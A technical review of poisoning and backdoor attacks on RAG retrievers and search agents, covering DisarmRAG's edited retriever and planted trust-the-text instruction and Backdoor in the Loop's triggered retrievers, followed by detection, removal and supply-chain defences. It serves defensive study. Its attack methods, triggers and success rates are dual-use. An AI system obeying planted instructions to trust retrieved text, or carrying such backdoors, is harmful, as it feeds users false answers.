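*DisarmRAG* starts from a weakness in earlier attacks on RAG, which succeed less often when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the generator) tells the generator to check the retrieved text for errors or to use its own knowledge. Across five attacks, such prompts cut the average success rate from 82.3% to 22.3%. The researchers call this resistance the generator's self-correction ability. The table shows the effect on PoisonedRAG when the attacker has no access to the retriever's weights.

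| Generator | Told only to keep answers short | Told to check the text and use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen-Max | 89% | 27% |

The system retrieved 96% of the malicious texts in every case, so retrieval didn't cause the drop. The generators received the false texts and often rejected them. This is a reason to doubt the high answer rates in older studies, which may have depended on generators that weren't instructed to check anything.

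To overcome this, the attacker also plants an instruction telling the generator to trust the retrieved text. Such an instruction has nothing to do with the user's question, so a normal retriever wouldn't return it. The researchers tried three existing methods of rewording it. Two ranked it first for at most 10% of questions. The third, GASLITE, always succeeded but produced gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) of 2,818, compared with 35 for normal text. They concluded that the attacker should change the retriever instead of the text. More recent work by Chang and colleagues weakens that argument somewhat, because it got unrelated instructions retrieved by adding as few as ten words or word fragments.

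The edit in *DisarmRAG* comes from a hypernetwork, a small network that produces weight changes for another network. The attacker computes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use for one question and one instruction, and the hypernetwork converts it into a low-rank change, the same form as a LoRA adapter. The attacker trains the hypernetwork beforehand with the loss

L = L_contrast + λ · L_keep

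L_contrast falls when the instruction is closer to the target question than to a similar question, and when the target question is closer to the instruction than to a similar but harmless one. L_keep penalises any change in the embeddings of the target question and the similar question by adding 1 − cos(old, new) for each.

This is the reverse of Clop and Teglia's attack. They froze the document vectors, so training moved the query vectors towards the malicious document. Here the penalty keeps the question vectors almost fixed, and training moves the instruction's vector towards the target question. One vector can't be close to several unrelated questions, so the researchers pair each target question with its own instruction. The attack might also fail if the question is reworded, because training pushes the instruction away from similar questions.

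The edited retriever returned the planted instruction every time. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, the attack produced the false answer in 94% of cases, compared with 48% for PoisonedRAG, the best of the other methods. It also succeeded in 94.75% of cases with DeepSeek-R1 and 93% with QwQ, two models that reason at length before answering. All three generators date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to skip checking when instructed to.

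On BEIR, the edited retriever's results differed from the original's by less than 1%. According to the researchers, fine-tuning a retriever directly often shifts its whole embedding space and makes normal retrieval worse. A clean loss term can limit that damage, but editing gets a similar result without the clean training set.

The researchers also ran the method from *TrojanRAG* and report that their own attack was more effective and harder to detect. This is some outside evidence that the earlier attack can be reproduced, although it comes from a team with a competing method. Liu and colleagues believe they were the first to use knowledge editing to attack RAG, but *DisarmRAG* had already described an edited retriever in 2025. If the two teams worked independently, their results support each other in showing that a small edit can redirect chosen questions, though neither replicates the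 other because their editing methods differ.

Both attacks require the attacker to know the target questions in advance and, usually, to plant text in the corpus. The attacker could change the targets by publishing new versions of the retriever, but the victim would have to install each update.

### Search agents with an unchanged corpus

A search agent writes its own queries, so an attacker can't predict exactly what the retriever will receive. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, however, every input includes the user's original question, so a trigger in that question remains throughout the search. The attacker trains on inputs from several rounds and adds up the losses.

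The first of the paper's three attacks hides useful evidence. For each triggered training input, the researchers took the passages that the original retriever had scored lowest, left out any that supported the answer, and used one of the rest as the positive passage. They trained a separate retriever for each of three triggers ("author", "how" and a pair of hash signs), with 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones (9.1% of the total). They then inserted the trigger into 1,000 questions from each of two sets. The table gives the agent's F1 for "author".

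| Questions and retriever | Original retriever | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.51 | 53.99 | 25.62 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.01 | 51.10 | 26.58 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.21 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.28 | 69.98 | 46.79 |

Across all three triggers, scores on normal questions rose by at most 1.92 points and fell by at most 1.52. With the trigger, F1 fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The drop was larger on HotpotQA, probably because its questions need facts from several documents and the agent is less likely to know the answer already.

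The trigger determines how many users this would affect. The word "author" appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions. "How" is far more common in everyday questions, so using it as the trigger would harm more users but give the operator more chances to notice the attack. Hardly anyone types two hash signs, so that trigger would mostly be useful to an attacker who can send queries or influence what others send.

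### One document in every round

The second attack keeps a chosen document in the results throughout the search. The researchers picked the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral, which was already in the corpus, and made it the positive for every question containing "author". The agent read the top three passages in each round.

| Questions and retriever | F1, no trigger | F1, trigger | Rounds, no trigger | Rounds, trigger | Article retrieved in every round |
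|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 57.04 | 28.07 | 2.22 | 3.00 | 100.0% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 56.59 | 26.49 | 2.23 | 3.11 | 99.8% |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 71.15 | 48.67 | 1.58 | 2.50 | 100.0% |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 71.47 | 46.30 | 1.61 | 2.56 | 99.9% |

The article was only one of the three retrieved passages, yet F1 fell about as far as in the first attack. The other two passages probably didn't help either, because once training has moved the query's vector next to the cathedral article, its nearest neighbours are likely to be passages on subjects similar to the article's.

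Some of the wrong answers came from the article's own text, which mentions Leonardo da Vinci. In one example, the agent correctly named the US president's helicopter as Marine One without the trigger, but answered "Leonardo da Vinci" when the trigger was present. These examples don't show how often such answers occur, because the researchers selected them and took them from a version of the retriever that they had processed further to hide the backdoor.

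This attack was slightly easier to notice on normal questions. F1 fell by as much as 2.37 points, and the article about a cathedral in Lombardy turned up in 1.8% to 2.7% of searches without the trigger, compared with none for the original retriever. An operator who kept a list of the most frequently retrieved documents might notice that the article appeared unusually often.

A real attacker would have to know that the chosen document is in the corpus, which is easy for Wikipedia or published manuals and much harder for a company's private files.

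### Longer and more expensive searches

The third attack is meant to keep the agent searching. The researchers trained a separate model, the judge, on records of earlier searches to distinguish passages that tended to appear in the round just before the agent stopped from those that appeared in earlier rounds. They then used the judge's scores to choose which passages the backdoored retriever would promote. The agent still decided when to stop. The table shows the changes the trigger caused in the weakest and strongest of three versions.

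| Version | Questions | Rounds | Tokens | Time | F1, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | HotpotQA | +16.4% | +13.5% | +6.2% | −12.6 |
| Low | TriviaQA | +24.9% | +19.9% | +27.0% | −9.1 |
| High | HotpotQA | +78.5% | +81.1% | +80.0% | −28.9 |
| High | TriviaQA | +87.9% | +86.8% | +125.9% | −24.0 |

The strongest version raised the average HotpotQA search from 2.2 rounds to 4.0 and from about 1,480 tokens to 2,680. This would nearly double an operator's token use on triggered questions, but at most six searches in 1,000 exceeded the agent's limit of 16,384 tokens. The times were measured on a server handling many questions at once, so they don't show how long a single user would wait.

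The judge may have contributed less than the design suggests. The cathedral attack wasn't designed to prolong searches, yet it made them 35% to 59% longer. Searches also got longer under the low version of the third attack, which promoted passages that the judge associated relatively strongly with stopping. An agent that finds nothing useful tends to search again, so any attack that hides the evidence will also prolong searches. The paper doesn't include a test that promotes random irrelevant passages, which would show how much the judge adds.

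All three attacks were tested on the same agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Under the strongest version of each attack, the agent's F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions was about 25 to 28, which may be roughly what it can answer from memory. A larger model can answer more from memory, and might also identify retrieved articles that are irrelevant to the question. The paper appeared in September 2026, so other teams have had little time to repeat the experiments.

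The results also depend on the user's question reaching the retriever in every round. Some search agents send only the query they have just written. With those agents, the trigger would work only if the agent repeated it, which is quite likely for a word such as "author" but unlikely for two hash signs.

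## Finding and removing a backdoor in a retriever

Most operators test a retriever on benchmark questions. A backdoor barely changes the average score, because few of those questions contain the trigger. If a fraction f of the questions contain the trigger and the score on those questions falls by D points, the average score falls by f · D points.

The backdoored E5 retriever in *Backdoor in the Loop* lowered the agent's F1 by 15.8 points on unmodified TriviaQA questions that contain the word "author". Such questions make up only 0.8% of TriviaQA, so the average F1 would fall by about 0.13 points, too little to notice.

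An operator who instead compared scores word by word, across thousands of words, would get many false alarms. A sample of 1,000 TriviaQA questions has only about eight with "author", so chance alone can easily move their average score by 15 points.

Benchmarks also come with their own document collections, which don't include the attacker's text. A backdoored retriever therefore can't return the planted document during the test, even if a question contains the trigger.

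### Screening the training pairs

An operator who has the fine-tuning data can look for bad pairs before training. One way is to score each query against its positive passage with a reranker from another source, then have a person read the lowest-scoring pairs. This should catch crude mislabelling.

Another check counts how many different queries share the same positive. Most passages answer a handful of questions, so a document that an attacker has paired with queries across a whole topic should stand out. Some legitimate documents, such as a returns policy, are also the positive for many queries, so a high count is only a reason to read the document.

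Neither check would find correctly labelled pairs with grammatical errors. Both checks also require the training data, so they can't be used for a downloaded checkpoint if the publisher hasn't released that data.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate filter on models that learn from images and text. The filter compares each image-caption pair with its neighbours. Similar images should usually have similar captions, so a pair that breaks this pattern is suspicious. The filter also looks for phrases that recur among suspicious pairs, and removes pairs that several such measures rank as highly suspicious. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. A simpler filter, which only scores how well each image matches its text, removed 36.5% of the poisoned pairs.

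The same approach might work for queries and documents, but these experiments didn't test it on text retrievers. In one attack, the filter missed the poison at every rate tested below 5%. It also removed 5% to 20% of the examples from datasets that contained no poison.

Finding most of the poison may not be enough either. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, the filter found 91% of the poisoned examples. In a separate test, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time after removal of only the examples the filter found, compared with 1.6% after removal of all the poison.

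### Looking for unusual query embeddings

Without the training data, an operator has to look for the backdoor in the retriever's behaviour. *Backdoor in the Loop* adapted several tests designed mainly for classifiers. Two of them rely on the idea that a trigger shifts the embedding of every query that contains it, so those queries should stand out from the rest.

*Activation clustering* looks for a separate group:

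1. Encode a sample of queries.
2. Reduce each embedding to at most 50 numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible.
3. Divide the queries into two clusters and treat the smaller one as suspicious.
4. Score each query by how much closer it is to the centre of the suspicious cluster than to the centre of the other.

*Spectral signatures* looks for a direction instead. The operator subtracts the average embedding ē from each embedding e, finds the direction v along which the results vary most, and gives each query the score

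((e − ē) · v)²

This works best when the trigger causes much of the variation in the embeddings. Suppose a share f of the queries contains the trigger, and the trigger moves each of their embeddings by the same distance m in the same direction. This adds f(1 − f)m² to the variance in that direction, which is 0.25m² if half the queries contain the trigger but only 0.029m² if 3% do. A rare trigger therefore has to move embeddings a long way to stand out from the ordinary differences between queries.

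Both tests need only the query embeddings, so a customer of a hosted service could run them. But the sample has to include queries with the trigger. If one query in 1,000 contains it, the sample needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one, and more to include enough of them to form a cluster.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Trigger inversion* searches for an input change that has an abnormally large effect on many queries. Some versions look for a change that drives them all to the same result. The version in *Backdoor in the Loop* puts an artificial token u in front of each query and adjusts it to maximise the average of

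D_suspect(q, u) − 0.5 · D_trusted(q, u)

where D(q, u) is one minus the cosine between the query's embedding without u and its embedding with u. Any added word moves the embeddings somewhat in both retrievers. The trigger should move them much further in the suspect retriever than in a trusted one, so the search should lead towards it. The test then scores each query by how closely any of its tokens resembles the reconstructed trigger.

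The search needs the model's weights and a clean retriever for comparison, but its sample of queries doesn't have to contain the trigger, which is a major advantage over clustering. But it adjusts only one token, so it suits a trigger word such as "author" better than a trigger that is a whole topic or a range of grammatical errors.

Trigger inversion has worked well on image encoders and on CLIP. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), a method called DECREE classified whole encoders as backdoored or clean. It was right every time in 14 of 18 scenarios. In one scenario where the attacker's targets were sentences, accuracy was 87.5%. The paper attributes this to the many ways of wording the same target, which may be a bigger problem for text retrievers.

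### Changing the query slightly, or the retriever

An operator can also add a harmless word to a query and see whether the search results change. *Backdoor in the Loop* did this with eight words, including "please" and "briefly", and measured the change with the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all documents in the two result lists that appear in only one of them. If one of the top three documents is replaced, two of the four documents appear in only one list, so the distance is 0.5.

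The results of a triggered query can be unusually stable or unstable as the rest of the query changes. When the backdoor promotes one document, that document tends to stay in the list whatever else the query contains. An operator can test for this by varying the query and comparing the lists of results, without access to the weights or embeddings.

Two related tests are based on the methods RAP and STRIP. The RAP-based test measures how far the query's embedding moves when the operator adds a word. The STRIP-based test joins half of one question to half of another and measures how varied the results are.

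The operator could also run the same queries through a trusted retriever and look for documents that only the suspect one ranks highly. This comparison uses result lists because the two models' embeddings usually aren't comparable. Legitimate fine-tuning changes rankings too, so a difference isn't proof of tampering. It is more suspicious if only the suspect retriever returns a document for unrelated queries, as happened with the article on Pavia Cathedral even without the trigger. The comparison would miss a backdoor that both retrievers had inherited from the same earlier model.

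### How well the tests worked on retrievers

The researchers ran seven tests on 1,000 unmodified MuSiQue questions. Thirty of these contained the trigger, "author", but no labels showed which ones. In each of 200 runs, the researchers set up the clustering, spectral and inversion tests using 128 random questions, about four of which contained the trigger on average, and then used the tests to score the other 872.

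The measure is AUROC, the chance (in percent) that a random triggered question scores higher than a random ordinary one. An AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average distance from 50, so the highest possible value is also 50. These results are for backdoors that the attacker had not tried to hide from detectors.

| Test | What it needs besides queries | Backdoor that hides evidence | Backdoor that promotes one article |
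|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Embeddings | 46.53 | 40.39 |
| Change in top results | Result lists | 44.63 | 33.95 |
| Activation clustering | Embeddings | 41.22 | 35.29 |
| Trigger inversion (PICCOLO) | Weights, trusted retriever | 39.99 | 26.72 |
| Trigger inversion (Neural Cleanse) | Weights, trusted retriever | 38.23 | 24.98 |
| Mixed questions (STRIP) | Result lists | 20.59 | 22.31 |
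| Embedding movement (RAP) | Embeddings | 11.35 | 6.33 |

Spectral signatures separated the two groups almost perfectly for the backdoor that hides evidence, while the RAP test performed about as well as guessing. The two trigger-inversion rows come from separate runs of the same program, so their agreement is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

The figures overstate how useful the tests would be in practice, because they ignore direction. A test that consistently gives triggered questions the lowest scores gets the same result as one that gives them the highest. An operator without labels doesn't know whether to investigate the highest or the lowest scores. For the backdoor that promotes one article, activation clustering had an average AUROC of only 68.14, although its average distance from 50 was 35.29. If every run had separated the groups equally well, about one run in four would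 have given the ordinary questions the higher scores.

False alarms are another problem when triggers are rare. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary questions would flag about 49 of the 970 in this set, along with at most 30 questions that contain the trigger. The operator could then read the flagged questions and look for a word that many of them share.

These tests also didn't measure whether a detector can tell a backdoored retriever from a clean one. A clean retriever might group questions about authors together too, since many of them concern books. Without results for a clean retriever, it's hard to know how much of the separation comes from the backdoor.

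An attacker can also weaken these signals while keeping the backdoor, so passing the tests doesn't prove that a retriever is clean.

### Checking the documents instead of the queries

Li and colleagues ran similar tests on their code-search backdoor, but looked for the planted code in the collection rather than for triggered queries. They also tried KillBadCode, which looks for tokens that are unusual in code and removes every piece of code that contains one. The table shows the percentage of planted pieces that each method found.

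| Word that sets off the backdoor | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| given | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| file | 55 | 0 | 70 |
| get | 75 | 0 | 55 |

These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of harmless code each method flagged. A detector that flagged a random 65% of the collection would also find about 65% of the planted code.

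There is direct evidence that KillBadCode's detections were accidental. The method never flagged the attacker's trigger names, and it flagged exactly the same tokens in a collection with no planted code.

The paper says its attack is harder to detect by clustering than two older attacks for all three words. Its figures contradict this for "get", where clustering found 75% of the new attack's code and 61% and 72% of the older attacks' code. Spectral signatures failed here but worked in *Backdoor in the Loop*. These results don't conflict, because renaming a variable in a document may barely move the document's embedding even if the trigger moves the query's embedding a long way.

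Long and colleagues tried to filter out their ungrammatical passages by computing each passage's probability under GPT-2, an old language model. They expected planted text to look less natural and so score lower. But the scores of the 100 planted passages overlapped with those of 210,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages, so no threshold would separate the two groups well. The same filter easily identified ten passages from an earlier attack, which had produced unnatural text. Filtering by the length of the embedding vector didn't separate the ungrammatical passages from the ordinary ones either.

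### Rewriting the query

Long and colleagues had more success with paraphrasing, which doesn't require finding the backdoor. They asked ChatGPT to paraphrase each ungrammatical question before the search, which corrected the grammar and so removed the trigger. The share of questions with an attacker's passage in the top five results fell from 6.59% to 0.10%, slightly below the 0.15% for questions that were correct to begin with. In the top 50, it fell from 15.26% to 1.33%.

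The researchers doubt that paraphrasing questions is a practical defense, because it can change a question's meaning and operators would have to set it up before they knew about an attack. They didn't report whether the paraphrased questions still retrieved the right passages.

How well the defence works also depends on the type of trigger. A paraphrase of a nutrition question is still about nutrition, so it wouldn't stop a backdoor that responds to that topic. If the trigger is the word "author", a paraphrase might remove it by replacing "Who is the author of" with "Who wrote", but it could just as easily add the word to a question that didn't contain it.

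### Trying to remove the backdoor

If an operator suspects that a retriever has a backdoor, the obvious repair is to train it further on clean pairs. *Backdoor in the Loop* tested this with 27,500 clean pairs, along with two other methods. Pruning set the 30% of weights closest to zero in the network's linear layers to zero before fine-tuning on clean pairs. Overwriting trained a second, known backdoor into the retriever and then trained it out, in the hope of removing the unknown one too.

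The table gives the agent's F1. Each treated row shows the version that scored best on triggered questions. The starting scores for overwriting match those of the backdoor that promotes the cathedral article.

| Retriever | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that hides evidence | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
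| After pruning and clean fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |
| Backdoor that promotes one article | 57.04 | 28.07 | 71.15 | 48.67 |
| After overwriting, many target documents | 53.64 | 27.54 | 70.64 | 47.72 |
| After overwriting, one target document | 55.96 | 25.99 | 70.99 | 47.97 |

A successful repair would raise the triggered scores to about the level of the untriggered ones. Fine-tuning on clean data for five epochs left the HotpotQA score at 25.46, slightly lower than before, and training for up to 30 epochs did no better. The largest gain on TriviaQA was less than one point, but a full repair needed about 25.

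Overwriting did not remove the original backdoor, even though the second backdoor was added and removed as intended. In a check on 512 training pairs, the retriever trained with one target document ranked that document first for every query after the second backdoor was added, and for no query after it was removed.

These results come from one retriever and one trigger word. The overwriting method was designed for image classifiers, and the researchers think it may be possible to adapt it better to retrieval. They pruned by the size of each weight rather than by how active each part of the network was on clean queries, so other forms of pruning may do better.

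### Why clean examples have so little effect

A simplified score helps to explain the failure of clean fine-tuning. Let T(q) be 1 if the query contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let A(d) be 1 for a document that the backdoor promotes and 0 for any other. Suppose that

s(q, d) = r(q, d) + m · T(q) · A(d)

where r is ordinary relevance and m is the strength of the backdoor. For a correctly labelled pair, the gradient of the contrastive loss is

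∂L/∂m = (T(q)/t) · Σ p(d), summed over the promoted documents among the negatives

If the query has no trigger, T(q) is zero, so the pair's gradient with respect to m is zero no matter how often training repeats the pair. The gradient is also zero if none of the negatives is a promoted document.

A correctly labelled query that contains the trigger can have a large effect. Suppose the temperature is 0.1, the promoted document scores 0.60 and the correct one scores 0.30. The promoted document's share is then 0.953, so the gradient on m is about 9.5 and training lowers m sharply.

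Real networks don't keep the two parts of the score in separate weights, so clean training may disturb the backdoor slightly. *Backdoor in the Loop* didn't test why clean fine-tuning failed or report how many clean training questions contained "author". If many did, this explanation would be incomplete.

If the explanation is right, an operator should identify the trigger before training on correctly labelled queries that contain it. *InverTune* (2025) applies a similar approach to models that learn from images and text. It identifies the attacker's target, reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes the model. *InverTune* reports lower attack success with little loss of normal performance, but it doesn't cover text retrievers.

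### Retraining from a trusted model

The more reliable remedy is to discard the suspect weights and fine-tune a trusted checkpoint on clean pairs. This can take less computation than a failed repair. Two epochs on 27,500 pairs, starting from the original E5 checkpoint, would process 40% as many examples as the five epochs of clean fine-tuning. Small models can also be trained on larger datasets with modest hardware. Li and colleagues trained CodeBERT on 412,178 pairs for up to six epochs with a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

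After retraining, the operator has to encode the corpus again, which took Karpukhin and colleagues about 70 GPU-hours for Wikipedia. An 8-billion-parameter retriever needs roughly 70 times as much computation per passage as their BERT encoder. A repair that changes the document encoder also requires encoding the corpus again, so retraining adds no encoding work by comparison.

Finding clean data for retraining may be harder than paying for the computing power. If the backdoor came from the fine-tuning pairs, training on them again will put it back, so the operator has to remove the bad pairs or collect new ones. If the general checkpoint itself is suspect, the operator needs another checkpoint whose origin they can verify, since few organisations could train one themselves.

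## Controls on data, weights and retrieval

Retraining from a trusted model works only if the operator has clean training pairs and knows which model to trust. Keeping records from the start makes both easier to establish.

### Before training

A team can first use a fixed version of each dataset. It keeps a copy of the reviewed files, computes a cryptographic hash of each one, and starts training only if the hashes still match. This stops an attacker who edits a shared dataset after the review or tampers with the team's own copy. It doesn't help with false pairs that were already in the reviewed files.

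For each pair, the team can also record who or what wrote the query, who labelled the positive, which version of the document it was, and which model chose the negatives. These records make it much easier to clean up after someone finds a false pair, though they don't reveal which pairs are false. If 300 pairs from one contributor turn out to be false, the team can delete that contributor's pairs and retrain. Without the records, it would have to search the whole dataset.

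A limit on queries per document makes topic backdoors harder to plant. Suppose a person must approve any document that is the positive for more than five queries. An attacker who wants 250 false pairs to avoid review then needs 50 documents instead of one. The team should count near-identical documents as one, or the attacker can submit 50 copies. The limit doesn't affect correctly labelled pairs with grammatical errors.

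User feedback needs its own limits because anyone who can search can produce it. An operator can cap the share of training pairs that come from clicks, and have a reranker or a person check each pair before training. After each update, the operator can run a fixed set of queries through the old and new retrievers and see which documents moved up. These limits stop a single user with a few fake sessions, but an attacker with many accounts can still influence rare queries.

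Some researchers have tried to make the retriever itself resistant through training. In *RAGuard*, a language model rewrote correct passages to include false statements, contradictions or faulty reasoning, and the rewritten passages became hard negatives. The loss was

L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

where d⁺ is the genuine passage. In 30% of the training examples, d⁻ is its false version, and in the rest it is a clean passage picked at random from the collection. The loss reaches zero once d⁺ scores at least 0.2 higher than d⁻. The researchers then placed similar false passages in the corpus. An attack succeeded if the false passage ranked above the genuine one and misled the generator. The published rates imply these counts:

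| Test | Queries that retrieved a false passage | Successful attacks, ordinary training | Successful attacks, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 5% poisoned | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| Natural Questions, 10% poisoned | 69 | 7 | 5 |
| Natural Questions, 20% poisoned | 139 | 4 | 9 |
| Natural Questions, 30% poisoned | 190 | 10 | 13 |
| NFCorpus, 30% poisoned | 2,481 | about 20 | about 17 |

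Adversarial training barely changed the attack success rate on NFCorpus, from 0.008 to 0.007. On Natural Questions, it helped at only one of the four poisoning levels, by two queries. The experiments covered only corpus poisoning and explicitly excluded backdoors. The method may be weak because a false passage often differs from the true one by a few words, and a retriever that learns to match topics gives both nearly the same vector.

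### Before deployment

Hashes can also protect a finished checkpoint, but the operator needs to know that the published hash is genuine. A digital signature lets the operator verify this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. The operator checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest, which won't match if even one weight has changed since signing.

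The operator also has to specify whose signature to accept, because an attacker can validly sign their own model. Signing then blocks the takeover of abandoned names that Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated, since registering an old owner's name doesn't give an attacker the owner's signing identity. It also blocks an attacker with a stolen upload token, unless the publisher's systems automatically sign every upload. Converting or quantising a signed model changes its files, so the original signature no longer covers them and the operator also has to trust whoever made the copy.

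A signature proves who published a file and that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the training data was clean. If a laboratory unknowingly trains on poisoned pairs and signs the result, the signature is valid and the backdoor is still there. The same is true if a contractor deliberately plants a backdoor before the file is signed.

A bill of materials covers some of what a signature leaves out. It is a machine-readable list of what went into a product, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe both models and datasets. For a retriever, the list should include:

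- the parent checkpoint and any other checkpoints merged into it
- each dataset, with its version and hash
- the model that selected the hard negatives
- the language model that wrote synthetic queries
- any teacher model used for distillation

If someone later finds poison in one of these datasets, an operator can search its bills of materials to identify every retriever that needs replacing. But a publisher can't list a parent model's training data if the parent's developer never disclosed it, and a malicious publisher can leave out the poisoned dataset.

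The operator must also choose between a general checkpoint from a well-known laboratory and a fine-tuned version from someone else. The fine-tuned version saves work but adds a supplier whose data and training the operator can't inspect. The operator can measure the benefit by comparing three options on its own queries: the general checkpoint, the same checkpoint combined with BM25, and the fine-tuned version. If the fine-tuned version finds the right passage for only six more queries out of 300, the gain may not justify the extra supplier.

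Choosing the general checkpoint avoids the risk of a compromised fine-tuned version or contractor, but the operator still depends on the laboratory's training data, much of which nobody has checked by hand. If the operator then fine-tunes the checkpoint, an attacker could again poison it through the operator's own training pairs.

### Control over who can add documents

Once the system is running, the operator can try to keep malicious documents out or limit their effect. The experiments below all tested these defences against corpus poisoning with an unmodified retriever, so how well they would work with a backdoored one can only be inferred.

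Most backdoors make the retriever return a document the attacker has planted, so restricting who can add documents makes them harder to exploit. An operator can require an identified account, record who added each document, and hold documents from new contributors for review. These controls keep out anonymous outsiders, but not an approved supplier or someone using a stolen account. They also don't stop a backdoor that hides the right passages or promotes a document already in the corpus.

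Automatic filtering of new documents is a poor substitute. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied a filter that rejects a new document if it would rank highly for too many queries on a sample list. They defeated it with ten harmless-looking documents clustered around one target question. In a collection of 100,000 documents, these took all ten places in the results, and a small generator repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions.

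They then trained classifiers to tell such a group from a genuine batch of documents on a narrow subject. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine batches, the best classifier caught 4.2% of the attacks. A detector that also had access to the queries people were sending caught all of them at the same false-alarm rate. Pathak and Sharma argue that no filter can make the distinction using only the documents and sample queries, but that records of who supplied each document can help.

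If the retriever is backdoored, whether such filtering works probably depends on the trigger. If the trigger is the whole topic of nutrition, the document tied to it would rank highly for every sample query on nutrition, and the filter might reject it. But if the trigger is a rare word that appears in none of the sample queries, the document would look normal.

Defences at this stage have had little attention. Of the 56 defence papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, only four are mainly about the integrity and origin of the documents. Only two of the 56 address attacks on queries or records that the attacker can't list in advance, compared with 31 of the 64 attack papers. A backdoor triggered by a topic is an attack of this kind.

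### Combining keyword and dense search

BM25 doesn't use the retriever's weights, so a backdoor can't change its scores. A typical hybrid system rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 for each query and combines them:

score = α · v + (1 − α) · b

Here v is the dense score, b is the BM25 score, and α is the weight on the dense score. Suppose α is 0.5 and a backdoored retriever gives a planted document the highest dense score, 1. If the document shares no words with the query, its BM25 score is 0 and its combined score is 0.5. A genuine passage with a dense score of 0.6 and a BM25 score of 0.9 gets 0.75 and ranks higher. The planted document drops out of the top five only if at least five passages score above 0.5. It can score higher if it contains words from the query.

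Hybrid search may help more against a backdoor that hides evidence. A correct passage with a dense score of 0.1 but the best BM25 score would get a combined score of 0.55, which could return it to the results.

Measured results against corpus poisoning vary widely. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents, one ordinary-looking and one containing harmful advice, in a collection of security questions and answers. The attack succeeded only if both documents reached the top five results for a target query. For the last column of the table, they also had to stay out of the results for most harmless queries.

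| Attack | Search | Documents | Both retrieved | Both retrieved, and usually hidden otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for dense search | Dense | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Tuned for dense search | Hybrid | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned for both | Hybrid | 2,000 | 100% | 20–44% |

Hybrid search stopped all 50 attacks tuned only for dense search, but an attacker who also tuned the text for BM25 got both documents retrieved every time. The paper compares the original attack's 38% with the later attack's 20–44%, but these figures measure different things. On the stricter measure, the attack tuned for both dense search and BM25 scored higher against hybrid search (20–44%) than the original attack did against dense search (6%). The much smaller collection may explain some of the difference.

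The paper also recommends giving BM25 at least half the weight. But the attack tuned for both kinds of search did best (44%) when BM25 had 70% of the weight and worst (20%) when BM25 had 30%. Thornton didn't measure how the weights affected normal search quality, so an operator would need to test this on its own queries.

Hybrid search helped much less in *SilentRetrieval*, lowering the share of questions that received the attacker's answer from 57.5% to 52.3%. The attack creates the planted text by altering the genuine passage that ranks first for the question, so the text probably keeps many of the words that BM25 matches.

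### Reranking and checks on the retrieved text

A reranker developed separately from the retriever can catch a planted document that ranks first only because of a backdoor. It hasn't learned the hidden association, so it should move an irrelevant document down. Its training data must also be separate, since a reranker trained on the same poisoned pairs could have learned the same association. Even a clean reranker may leave a false document near the top if it is on the right topic, and it can only reorder the documents the retriever shortlists.

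*SilentRetrieval* tested reranking on Natural Questions, both alone and combined with other defences. In the last row, the generator answers from each of five passages separately and the system takes the most common answer. The adapted attack also optimises its text to score well with the reranker, and with BM25 where the system uses it. All figures are percentages.

| System | Planted text in top ten | Attacker's answer given | Attacker's answer given, adapted attack |
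|---|---|---|---|
| Dense search | 84.6 | 57.5 | not applicable |
| Dense search and reranker | 73.2 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 67.3 | 41.5 | 44.1 |
| Hybrid search, reranker and voting | 67.3 | 25.6 | not reported |

Each defence helped, but all of them combined still failed for about a quarter of the questions and took six times as long. The main generator was Llama-2-7B, which is several years old, so the answer rates may not apply to current systems. Voting should help most when a backdoor promotes a single document, because the other passages can outvote it. Voting fails when the attacker controls most of the results, as in Pathak and Sharma's attack.

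Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that many corpus attacks also weaken when the system splits documents into chunks. They divided the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's. With a chunk size of 128, the median ratio was about 0.3 for three existing attacks, well below the 0.7 that a chunk typically needed to survive reranking. The median was 0.81 for an attack they designed so that each chunk made sense alone. Chunking therefore offers little protection against a planted text short enough to fit in one chunk.

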